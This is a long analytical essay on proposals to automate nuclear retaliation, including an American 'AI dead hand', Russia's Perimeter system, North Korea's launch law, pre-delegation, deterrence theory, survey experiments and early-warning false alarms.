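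Satellites and radars offer better protection because they observe different physical effects, and Lowther and McGiffin want to keep both. But the software that interprets their data may share a weakness. No country has attacked another with nuclear missiles, so engineers would have to train and test the algorithms on simulated attacks. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, raised this concern in an interview with Field for *Strangelove redux* (2019). If the people who wrote the simulations assumed that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, several different algorithms could all learn to dismiss a real attack by five, and their agreement would look like confirmation that there was no attack.

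Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, asked how errors would build up as one subsystem passed its output to the next, and what this would mean for dual phenomenology. They identified 99 American NC3 subsystems from public sources and judged about 39 percent of them plausible candidates for deep learning, which learns patterns from large amounts of data. None of the designers they spoke to had said they planned to use it there. If many subsystems adopted similar methods, an error early in the chain could reach two supposedly separate checks.

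The unanimity rule can also prevent the system from confirming a real attack. Suppose three algorithms each recognise a real attack 95 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent. All three will recognise it only about 86 percent of the time, so roughly one real attack in seven would go to a human. That is acceptable in manual mode, but it is a serious weakness in automatic mode because the system is meant to guarantee a reply.

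Lowther and McGiffin also point to about three dozen American accidents involving nuclear weapons since 1950, none of which caused a nuclear explosion, and credit redundant safety features. This record is encouraging, but those features only had to prevent a weapon from detonating, whereas a response system has to decide what counts as an attack and which response suits it. Having several algorithms agree would not provide for a scenario that the president never considered.

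### The critics and Lowther's reply

The 2019 article drew a quick and mostly hostile response. At a conference that September, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was asked about an American dead hand. "My immediate answer is 'No. We do not,'" he said, according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). Shanahan otherwise strongly supported military AI and expected American weapons to use it.

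Critics of the proposal disagreed about whether warning time was shrinking. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that it was not shrinking in the way the proposal claimed. He wrote that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long flight, so leaders would have more time to respond, even if they could not tell exactly where it would land. He considered cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington a genuine danger, but one the United States had lived with for decades. CSIS's *Bad Idea* allowed that the proposal's diagnosis might be correct but objected to the remedy. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* agreed that warning time was shrinking but still opposed a machine that could launch.

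A shorter window matters less if the United States does not have to respond within it. Horowitz told Field that a secure second-strike capability makes waiting possible, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* notes that nothing requires a president to launch when sensors report incoming missiles. Lowther and McGiffin had anticipated part of this objection and answered that relying on a second strike means accepting a first one. That is true, but an automatic response does not stop the incoming missiles either. It can save American lives only by deterring the attack or destroying weapons the opponent has not yet fired.

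O'Brien's other main objection was that a machine would have to rely on incomplete or false information. The proposal had mentioned a computer champion at Go, but in Go both players can see every piece on the board. In a crisis, an opponent would try to feed American sensors false data, and in a conventional war it might destroy some of them. People would struggle to interpret what remained, and O'Brien saw no sign that a machine would do better. He preferred to use AI to sort intelligence for human analysts. To protect the president's ability to give orders, he suggested mobile command posts, backup communications and restoring mid-air refuelling to the next Air Force One.

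CSIS asked how certain a machine would have to be that an attack was real before launching nuclear weapons. In one test, Amazon's facial recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon replied that the testers had used the default confidence threshold of 80 percent instead of the 95 percent it suggested for law enforcement. The right threshold for a nuclear launch is not obvious. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real attacks. Engineers also could not easily check whether "99 percent" was accurate, because there is no record of real attacks to test it against.

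Lowther (2019) answered the critics that October in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. He complained that they had attacked a straw man, though he admitted that he and McGiffin had picked a provocative title to attract readers. He wrote that AI was one of four possibilities and that the underlying concern was that the command system might fail before a president could use it. He expected time pressure to change the usual order of "detect, decide, direct" to "decide, detect, direct", so that the president would decide before the attack.

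He also thought critics held AI to an unfair standard. People make mistakes because of stress, bias and groupthink, and the United States has avoided nuclear disaster by using layers of protection rather than relying on perfect individuals. AI would need similar layers. He saw no reason to assume that AI's weaknesses in 2019 would last five or ten years.

Lowther has been largely right on that last point, since AI has improved enormously and objections based on the clumsy software of 2019 now carry little weight. But better software does not supply records of real nuclear attacks or show what a president would have wanted in an unforeseen case. His comparison with human error is also reasonable, but it is a stronger argument for adding a machine to the existing layers than for automatic mode, which removes the human layer. He rejected the view that the new weapons posed no substantial threat,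 but did not answer O'Brien's point about the speed of glide vehicles.

The 2024 article seems to be the fullest public version of the design. Lowther has since written about other subjects, including battlefield nuclear weapons, for Global Security Review, a publication of the institute where he works. Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, quoted a sentence of his from the 2019 article in favour of an automated response system. Hirsh's article, which Kritik Bakis reposted, found that a modern dead hand was being discussed, "if only by a minority". Even some supporters of AI in nuclear planning reject the central step. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, favoured using AI to study how conflicts escalate but opposed letting a computer decide to use nuclear weapons.

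## Retaliation arranged in advance: Perimeter and other cases

Several governments have arranged in advance for nuclear retaliation that could go ahead even if an attack killed their leaders. One such system is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, which Lowther and McGiffin wanted their proposed machine to surpass. Popular accounts say Perimeter could fire the Soviet arsenal on its own. A Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command said that people in a bunker would make the final decision, but in 2026 one of Perimeter's developers wrote that the modernised system could also retaliate automatically.

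### Why the Soviet Union built it

Perimeter grew out of a strategy of absorbing a nuclear attack and then retaliating, which a Soviet commission recommended in the late 1960s (Podvig, 2025). In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist in Russian nuclear forces, gives two reasons why the Soviet Union did not plan mainly to launch on sensor warnings alone. American missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos. The Soviet Union also had no radars far outside its borders, so it would have detected incoming warheads too late for a considered decision.

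The weakness of waiting was that very few people could order a launch, and an attack might kill them before they did. Soviet engineers began work on Perimeter in the 1970s, and it entered service in January 1985. Those dates come from the exiled Kremlin opponent Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*

### From a crisis to a launch order

In peacetime, the Soviet command system physically could not carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to send what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which connected the channels that would carry the order to the forces. He believes the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff had to agree to it on a conference call. Because this command did not launch anything, they could send it on evidence too weak to justify a launch.

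The command also gave at least one reserve command post conditional permission to retaliate. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book that Podvig edited in 2001, sets out three conditions:

- The supreme commander has authorised this kind of retaliation in advance, probably at the same time as the preliminary command.
- Detectors have recorded nuclear explosions on the country's territory. They apparently measure seismic waves and other effects of an explosion.
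- Equipment in the command system has confirmed that contact with the supreme commander no longer exists.

If all three hold, authority passes to the duty officers in the post, who can send a launch order using codes of their own.

By then the attack might have cut the cables and destroyed the radio stations, so Perimeter includes command rockets, which carry a transmitter instead of a warhead. They broadcast the launch order and codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos can then launch without action by their crews. Submarines and bombers can probably also receive the signal, directly or through relay stations. The first command rocket was a converted silo missile, but later versions were mobile. Khodorkovsky reports that Russia planned to receive a new one by 2025.

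Everything after the officers' order can therefore happen automatically, which may be one reason why people often describe the whole system that way.

### What insiders have said and what others have inferred

Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from a few people. Bruce Blair first described it publicly, and his source was Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had worked on Soviet nuclear command. The 2001 chapter drew mainly on Blair and also on Yarynich, so accounts that agree may be repeating the same source. According to the chapter's notes, there is "almost no information" about the Russian command system. Yarynich later clarified that the final decision belonged to people in the protected post.

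The accounts conflict on important details. Khodorkovsky writes that leaders would activate Perimeter after detecting a missile attack, whereas the 2001 chapter allows for activation before that. The earlier leaders activate it, the longer a mistake could trigger it. According to the chapter, Perimeter requires a loss of contact with the supreme commander, but Podvig in 2025 added the loss of the General Staff's central command post. The National Interest's *Dead Hand* mentions only lost communication with the General Staff. Vice retells an account by the journalist William Broad in which seismic signals and severed communications would be enough to launch the command rockets without any action by officers.

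Soviet designers planned an automatic version of Perimeter. Leaders would have activated it at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would have launched unless someone sent an order to stop within a set time. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the planners rejected it because they might have been unable to stop the process once it began.

The idea persisted until at least 1985, when Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's defence industry department, complained in a memorandum that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had received too little attention. Under the proposal, leaders would have switched the system to automatic when war seemed imminent and notified the adversary. Podvig concludes from Soviet documents that the proposal lacked support and that the system never operated in this way, but he adds that outsiders do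 not know how much freedom the officers in the reserve post would have. Even if those officers held the final decision, their orders might leave them little choice.

### The bunker under Mount Kosvinsky

In September 2026, the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch, The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group that Khodorkovsky founded, reported that Russia had greatly expanded a command bunker under Mount Kosvinsky in the Urals. Russian officials call the bunker Object 1335. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) explains that its reporters collected more than two million documents from a public Russian procurement database during 2024.

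The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia upgrades secret Ural bunker tied to ‘Dead Hand’ nuclear command system* (2026) lists what the military ordered for the site between 2018 and August 2024. The reporters counted only what they could document with certainty, so the true amounts are probably higher.

| Item | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Steel | At least 22,000 tonnes |
| Cement | At least 56,500 tonnes |
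| Electrical cable | About 600 km |
| Steel pipe | 170 km |
| Ventilation units | 182 |
| Electrical substations | 21 |

The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for steel, about 20,000 tonnes. One of the two outlets reports an engineer's estimate of the concrete as 150,000 cubic metres, and the other as 150,000 square metres of surface. Cubic metres fit the cement figure better, since that volume would mean about 380 kilograms of cement per cubic metre, an ordinary mix.

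The military also bought filters against radioactive dust, earthquake-resistant electrical equipment and about five megawatts of refrigeration, enough to cool a large amount of electronics. Construction records list at least 24 underground spaces, and the main entrance is about 2.5 kilometres from the emergency exits. One procurement document lists requirements for control and communications systems and permanent facilities for staff on combat duty. This is strong evidence of a large, hardened, staffed command post, but the records don't reveal what rules its computers follow.

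In November 2020, The Moscow Times (2020) reported President Putin's announcement that an "absolutely secure" post for controlling strategic nuclear forces was almost finished. Putin did not name the site. It may have been Kosvinsky, since purchases for that site peaked in 2020 and 2021, but they continued for years after he called the work nearly complete. The 2001 chapter placed a superhardened command centre under a different mountain, Yamantau, so Russia may have more than one.

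The evidence linking Object 1335 to Perimeter comes largely from articles by Russian officers. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. In 2022 he wrote that work was under way at Object 1335 to put Perimeter's automation system on experimental duty. A Colonel Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the site had gone on combat duty in 2023. Khalin wrote in 2026 that it had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

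Khodorkovsky reports that Khalin distinguished an "automated" mode from an "automatic" one. In the automated mode, as Khodorkovsky explains it, a person makes the final decision. In the automatic mode, once leaders switch the system on, it can retaliate without another human decision if the programmed conditions hold. If that is what Khalin meant, Russia has built what Soviet leaders declined to build. But Khalin was describing what the system can do, not how Russian leaders have set it, and a developer may describe his own work generously.

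### Podvig's reply

Danwatch described the construction as reactivating a site that analysts had long thought dormant. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, told its reporters that the Russians were "probably putting the Dead Hand back into operation".

Podvig accepted that Russia had built the facility but rejected the idea that the system had been revived. "Nothing was ever deactivated," he told The Insider. He repeated the point on 29 September in a post titled *Is the Dead Hand back?*, writing that "it never went away" (Podvig, 2026). He described the Kosvinsky bunker as part of a system that people call, "not quite correctly", the Dead Hand or Perimeter. In his view, the bunker belongs to Russia's wider nuclear command system, while Perimeter is mainly a backup means of communication whose rockets launch only on a human order.

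The officers' articles fit Podvig's view that the system never stopped working, because a military can install and test new equipment while the old stays on duty. They are harder to reconcile with his view of automation. His description of Perimeter relies on a 2001 book and Soviet documents from the 1980s, whereas Khalin wrote about equipment developed since the mid-2000s. The Soviet decision against an automatic mode is good evidence about the original system, but Russian leaders could have decided differently later.

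### Whether Perimeter made an early launch less likely

With Perimeter, Soviet leaders who received warning of an attack did not have to launch at once for fear that nobody would be left to retaliate. They could send the preliminary command and wait to see whether anything exploded, because officers in the reserve post could still retaliate if the leaders were killed. If the alarm was false, there would be no explosions, so the officers would not launch.

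Podvig's account supports this argument. He writes that Soviet forces were not under pressure to "use them or lose them", because the planners expected heavy losses and needed only a fraction of their missiles to survive. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack and could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Leaders could also decide not to retaliate, for example if a single missile or explosion looked like an accident.

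However, Soviet leaders could gain this time without automating the decision. If a command post, a communication link and some missiles survived, officers could give the order. The Soviet Union also did not try to explain its procedures to the United States, so they could offer American planners little reassurance. Even the preparations carried some risk because, according to the 2001 chapter, an opponent could interpret a move to high alert as a sign that the other side was ready to strike.

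Current Russian policy puts less emphasis on waiting for an attack to land before retaliating. Russia's 2020 doctrine allowed it to use nuclear weapons after receiving "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were heading for its territory or that of its allies. In 2024 Russia extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be partly intended to keep an attacker uncertain, and that the basic procedures have probably stayed the same.

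### North Korea's law of 2022

A North Korean law of September 2022 states that if an attack places the command system over the country's nuclear forces "in danger", "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". The strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance", according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. The law therefore makes public the trigger for a predetermined response option.

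That trigger is much broader than Perimeter's. Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, does not have to be dead or out of contact, and no nuclear weapon has to explode. Conventional strikes on North Korean communications might be enough. North Korea has not explained who would judge that the danger was real, or whether "automatically" means by a computer or by officers acting on standing orders. The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* reports analyst Ankit Panda's view that a senior official might authorise the strike if Kim were dead.

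North Korea's parliament revised the constitution in March 2026. South Korea released the text in May, and North Korea published it in full in November (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*). Article 89 gives Kim command over the nuclear forces and lets him delegate to the state's nuclear command organisation the authority to use them.

Analysts disagree about whether this changed anything in practice. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) calls it North Korea's first mention of nuclear delegation. The institute, an American research group, thinks Kim may be loosening central control because South Korea plans precision strikes on North Korean leaders and launchers. *Quick Take* (2026), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea,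 says it is highly probable that the article only publicises existing plans. The 2022 law supports 38 North's reading, because a strike could hardly follow Kim's death unless somebody or something else already had permission to order it.

The automatic strike clause that The News, a Pakistani newspaper, quoted in May 2026 is nearly identical to the one from 2022, although the paper presented the strike as part of the new changes. Article 89 allows delegation but doesn't mention an automatic strike. Andrei Lankov, a historian at Kookmin University in Seoul, told the paper that American and Israeli attacks on Iran's leaders had been a "wake-up call" for North Korea.

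### Eisenhower's pre-delegation

President Eisenhower prepared for a loss of contact with the president through pre-delegation, which means giving subordinates advance permission to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. This required no special machinery. Eisenhower approved the policy in 1957, and by the end of 1959 his administration had written the instructions for senior commanders. The National Security Archive later published declassified versions of these instructions.

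Under Eisenhower, American commanders could use nuclear weapons in response to an attack if there was no time to get a decision from the president or a successor. The permission covered retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States and, in some circumstances, the defence of major American forces abroad. Eisenhower kept the permission secret and wanted allies and the public to believe that only the president could order nuclear use.

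The safeguard was the commander's judgement. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate facing a substantial Soviet military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if a communications failure at either end of the line kept him from reaching the president.

### The British letters

A new British prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of each of the country's four nuclear missile submarines. The letter gives orders in case a nuclear attack has destroyed the British government. It stays in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only after concluding that this has happened. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one of the commander's checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

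Officials destroy the letters unopened when a prime minister leaves office, so their contents stay secret. Published accounts usually list four possible orders: retaliate, hold fire, use your own judgement, or put the submarine under an ally's command. The advance instruction may therefore be to do nothing, and an enemy cannot know whether it is.

The submarine is hard to find, so its commander also has time to keep listening for signs that the government has survived before opening the safe. An American commander under attack in 1959 might have had only minutes to decide whether the president was unreachable.

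### The four arrangements compared

| | Trigger | Last human decision | Secrecy | Ability to call it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Advance permission, nuclear explosions on home territory and loss of contact with leaders | Officers in the reserve post, or the leaders who switched on the automatic mode that Khalin describes | Secret in Soviet times; officers have since written about it | Officers can withhold the order; it is unclear whether anyone could stop the automatic mode |
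| North Korea's 2022 law | An attack that endangers the nuclear command system | Unknown, perhaps a senior official | The law is public but the strike plan is not | Unknown |
| Eisenhower's pre-delegation | An attack that leaves no time to reach the president | A senior military commander | Secret for decades | The president could withdraw permission, and a commander could hold fire |
| British letters | A submarine commander's conclusion that the government no longer exists | The commander, who must decide to open the letter and act on it | The practice is public but the letters are secret | A surviving prime minister can send other orders, and the commander can wait |

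Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so a strike can be called off only before launch, and only if someone has both the authority and the information to do so.

### A mistaken loss of contact

A technical fault may cut off contact with a leader. In 1997 Russia's defence minister, Igor Rodionov, warned President Yeltsin that the country's nuclear command systems, including its deep bunkers, were falling apart. "No one today can guarantee the reliability of our control systems," he wrote, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*. If such a fault cut the reserve post off from Moscow, it would satisfy one of Perimeter's conditions even though the leaders were unharmed.

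Perimeter also requires nuclear explosions, so a broken cable alone would not meet its conditions. The two conditions would almost never both hold by mistake if they always arose independently, but one event could cause both. An accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow might register on the detectors and cut the lines to the leadership. A limited strike might do the same, even if the leaders had survived and were trying to end the war. In a crisis, they might already have given the advance permission, and every condition for a launch order would then be met.

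An officer in the post could still ask how many explosions there had been or try to reach another command centre. An automatic system would make such checks only if its designers had thought to include them.

People in the Soviet system did sometimes distrust the orders they received. Khodorkovsky recounts Podvig's account of a 1970s incident in which headquarters mistakenly told missile units to prepare to fire. Only one command post followed the procedure as written, because most commanders suspected something was wrong. The same suspicion could lead officers to ignore a genuine order, and a government that feared this might see it as a reason to remove them from the decision.

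## Why a state might want an automatic response

An opponent who expects leaders or officers to hesitate before retaliating may decide an attack is worth the risk. An automatic response would remove that hesitation. This appeals to states that fear a decapitation strike, and could also appeal to a state that wants to frighten others into giving way.

### The commitment problem

Carrying out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power would probably ruin the state that made it. Suppose a government promises a nuclear strike if a rival invades its ally. A strike after the invasion would not undo it and could bring nuclear retaliation on the government's own cities. The rival can foresee this and may conclude that the threat is empty. This is known as the commitment problem, in which a government wants others to believe it will do something that it would later have good reason not to do.

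As Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) recall in *Out of the Loop*, French president Charles de Gaulle questioned whether the United States would really "trade New York for Paris". The same doubt applies to continuing a nuclear exchange. A government that has lost some of its cities could still lose the others, so an enemy with missiles in reserve might expect it to stop.

A state's threat of nuclear retaliation is most believable when it is meant to deter a massive attack on the state's own territory. Political scientists disagree about whether nuclear threats are useful for much else. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence in the historical record that such threats help a state do more than defend itself.

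### Schelling's two answers

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1960) described two ways to make such a threat believable, one of which is to give up the power to back down. His example was the American troops stationed in Europe as a "trip wire", because a Soviet attack would have drawn the United States into the war whether or not its leaders still wanted to fight. A state that says only that it *may* act admits that it still has a choice, and its opponent will guess that it would rather not act.

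His other answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A state takes a step, such as entering a limited war, that could lead to a general war without anyone choosing it, perhaps through a false alarm or an officer's panic. A leader who would never deliberately order a general war can still credibly make one more likely, and the opponent can lower the risk by withdrawing.

Schelling thought that when a state might have misjudged its opponent, threatening a risk of war was safer than threatening certain war. If a leader threatens certain war and the opponent goes ahead anyway, the leader must start the war or lose credibility. A leader who has created only a one-in-twenty risk can wait, and will probably avoid war. The threat also remains after war is avoided once because, as in Russian roulette, surviving one turn does not make the next one safe.

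An automatic response could serve either purpose. A perfectly reliable machine would be a firm commitment, while one that might misfire during a crisis would add a risk that neither side fully controlled. Other ways of binding a leader, such as public promises or pre-delegation to officers, still leave the final choice to a person. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) quotes the political scientist Dan Reiter, who wrote that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

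### The Estonia experiments

No state has openly used an automated launch system to coerce another, so Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested the idea with survey experiments in Britain. They preregistered their predictions before collecting the data.

Respondents read that in 2030 Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound to help defend. Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, he had announced that artificial intelligence would launch the attack automatically if Russia's sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. Respondents given the automated version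 also read that the system was switched on.

Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. Each member of the public saw one of the two versions. In the second survey, the researchers dropped the sentences saying whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because that wording might have exaggerated the contrast. They kept the milder wording for the Members of Parliament (MPs). Because there were so few MPs, each saw both versions, in random order.

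| Effect of automation, compared with human control | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060 people) | MPs, October 2024 (117 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 percentage points lower |
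| Estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake | Over 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In the first survey, 20 percent of respondents who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read about the human-controlled one. Automation deterred some respondents, but between 42 and 47 percent still supported crossing the line.

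The MPs' answers are harder to explain. On average, they did not find the automated threat more believable, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, and that some preferred to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought that voters would more readily accept their backing down from something as unprecedented as an automated launch system. The survey provides no direct evidence for either explanation, and a difference of nine percentage points among 117 MPs is only about ten people.

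The size of the effect also depends on the comparison and the measure. Before reading either version of the threat, respondents had seen a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. On a seven-point scale of willingness to back down, MPs moved 0.39 points between that warning and an explicit threat under human control, and only another 0.18 when the threat was automated. When Schwartz and Horowitz instead counted how many MPs supported crossing the line, automation accounted for about 9 of the 13 percentage points between the vague warning and the automated threat. So it is unclear whether a state would gain more from automating its threat or from making it explicit.

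### What the threat might cost

Schwartz and Horowitz expected an automated threat to harm the state that made it. They predicted that Britons would see Russia as more dangerous, want more military spending and become less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. In the public surveys, the automated threat had none of these effects when compared with an explicit threat under human control. It had them only when compared with the vague warning, and so did the human-controlled threat. The harm came from openly threatening nuclear use, so a state that had already done so would do itself little further harm by automating the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz did not ask the MPs these questions.

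The public's greater fear of an accident might lead a frightened opponent to back down, as Schelling's second answer implies, but it might also turn the threatening state's own citizens against the system.

These are answers to a survey about an imaginary war in which Russia used a threat to try to keep land it had seized. Lowther and McGiffin want a machine to guarantee retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States, a threat that opponents already have strong reason to believe. The experiments therefore support the worry that an aggressor could exploit automation more than they support the case for an American dead hand.

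### A wargame about losing control of the weapons

A state may also turn to automation because it fears its orders will not get through. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied this fear with a wargame that 580 people played in 115 teams. The players included military officers, officials, academics, business people and students, and about one in six had nuclear expertise.

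Each team acted as the cabinet of an invented country in a dispute with an equally strong nuclear neighbour. In the opening scenario, the neighbour took over a border region. In the next, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces. The researchers varied two facts at random, which produced four conditions:

- The team could use a cyberattack to cut the neighbour off from its nuclear weapons.
- The neighbour could do the same to the team.
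- Both sides had such a weapon.
- Neither side had one.

The researchers told vulnerable teams that the attack would probably succeed and that it was unclear how to prevent it. None of the vulnerable teams without a cyberweapon of their own fired their nuclear weapons, although a common prediction is that such teams would fire them before losing control of them. In the more violent scenario, 9 percent of all teams used nuclear weapons, and all of those teams had the cyberweapon. Many players on the vulnerable teams said their vulnerability had made them more cautious.

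But vulnerability also led teams to give up control. Schneider and colleagues wrote that "many teams" chose pre-delegation or automation, but did not say how many. One team planned to let lower-level commanders retaliate for either a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on the command system, and to tell the neighbour about this plan. Another wrote that it would "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Schneider later told the journalist Ross Andersen that players had sought complete automation in many games, but that they seldom explained how it would work or whether anyone could build it in time.

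The game is good evidence that automation attracts people under this kind of pressure, but it can't show whether automation would have helped them. Teams had no live opponent, and nobody worked out what happened after they submitted their plans, so a team that gave a machine control of its weapons never had to deal with a false alarm or the neighbour's reaction. The cyberattack was also a worst case. The researchers noted that such a powerful attack would be unlikely unless a country had a highly centralised command system with few backups.

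Another possible remedy is to spread command systems over more sites and links so that no single attack could disable them, as Schneider and colleagues recommended. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* addresses the same weakness, arguing that highly centralised command networks can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. A more dispersed system would ease the fear of losing control while leaving the decision with people.

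### Proving that the machine exists

A commitment can influence only an opponent who knows about it and believes it. Perimeter could not have deterred an American president who had never heard of it. Schwartz and Horowitz compare automation to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car. The other driver can see the wheel go, but an opponent cannot as easily see that software controls a state's response.

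In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz explain that a state would be very unlikely to share the program's source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Even a state willing to take that risk would struggle to prove that its system was running the disclosed code. A test launch would show that the system could fire, but not that it was switched on during a crisis or that leaders had no way to stop it.

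Any nuclear state can falsely claim that its response is automatic. If opponents back down when they hear this, the state gains influence without the danger of an accidental launch, so a false claim can serve it better than a true one. Opponents who understand this have reason to doubt every such claim, and their doubt reduces what a state could gain by really automating.

An opponent might still partly believe a state's claim that it has an automatic response. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that recent progress in AI makes such a system technically plausible. An opponent might also believe the claim if the government making it was losing a war or did not trust its own officers. A public announcement puts a leader's reputation at stake, and spies or intercepted messages could confirm that the system exists. Even a modest chance that the system is real could make crossing the state's red line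 look too dangerous.

The surveys cannot settle how often this would work, because respondents learned that intelligence agencies had already confirmed the system. Their answers show how people might react once convinced, but not whether a state could convince them, which is the hardest part. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* gives another reason for caution. In a series of crisis games in early 2023, players with at least ten years of national security experience received different information about how far a rival had adopted AI, and it had no observable effect on their strategy. The games concerned AI across a rival's whole security system rather than automatic nuclear launch, but they suggest that a general reputation for military AI would not be enough.

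### Why deterrence does not stop a false alarm

If the opponent believes the machine will retaliate and decides not to attack, deterrence has worked. But the machine can still fire if its sensors falsely detect an attack. The threat of retaliation cannot prevent this, because it influences only the opponent's decision, and a false alarm does not depend on that decision.

An automatic response can deter attacks more effectively and still increase the overall risk of nuclear war. In a hypothetical crisis, the opponent has a 2 percent chance of attacking if people control the response, and those people would catch any false alarm. Automation halves the chance of an attack to 1 percent but adds a 3 percent chance of a mistaken launch, so the total risk of nuclear war rises from 2 to about 4 percent. Automation makes war less likely only if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than it raises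 the chance of a mistaken launch. In this example, it could lower the chance of an attack by at most 2 percentage points, and a state whose submarines already deter attack has even less to gain.

The risk of a mistaken launch can also weaken deterrence. Schelling pointed out that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it carries an implied promise to leave the enemy unharmed in return for compliance. The more likely the machine is to fire by mistake, the less an opponent can rely on that promise, and the less it gains by holding back.

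The risk of an accident puts pressure on an opponent only to the extent that the opponent can reduce it. This limits how far a defender of automation could use Schelling, who treated such risk as a source of pressure, to argue that some of it is useful. If leaders switch on the automatic system during a crisis, the opponent can lower the risk by ending the crisis. The opponent can do nothing about a faulty chip or a satellite that misidentifies sunlight as a rocket plume.

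Letting a person veto the launch would guard against such errors but bring back the commitment problem. Schwartz and Horowitz did not test a threat with an announced veto, so their results do not show how much of the effect would remain.

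## False alarms: how they arise and how far an alarm can be believed

An automatic response is only as reliable as the warning that triggers it. American and Soviet warning systems both gave false reports of nuclear attack, and in the best-known cases people recognised the mistake. An automatic system would have had to detect the error without them. Probability theory helps to explain why most attack warnings are false even when the warning system is very good, and how sure a government should be before it acts.

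### How often the American system raised an alarm

In June 1980, after two false alarms in four days, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes four command posts that assessed warnings together. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, was in Nebraska. The other two posts were the Pentagon's war room and its backup in Maryland.

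When sensors picked up something that might be a missile, duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference, a call to evaluate the data. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers, who could take steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but by October 1980 nobody had called one.

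| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers therefore evaluated a possible threat about every five days in 1979 and every two or three days in early 1980. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists another threat assessment conference on 6 June 1980, but NORAD's chronology in Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980) records only a display conference that day.

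Many false alarms began with sensors that were working properly. An infrared satellite has to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, so it also picks up other sources of heat in the atmosphere and on the ground. Radars have a similar problem. In 1960 an American warning radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after picking up echoes from the moon, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

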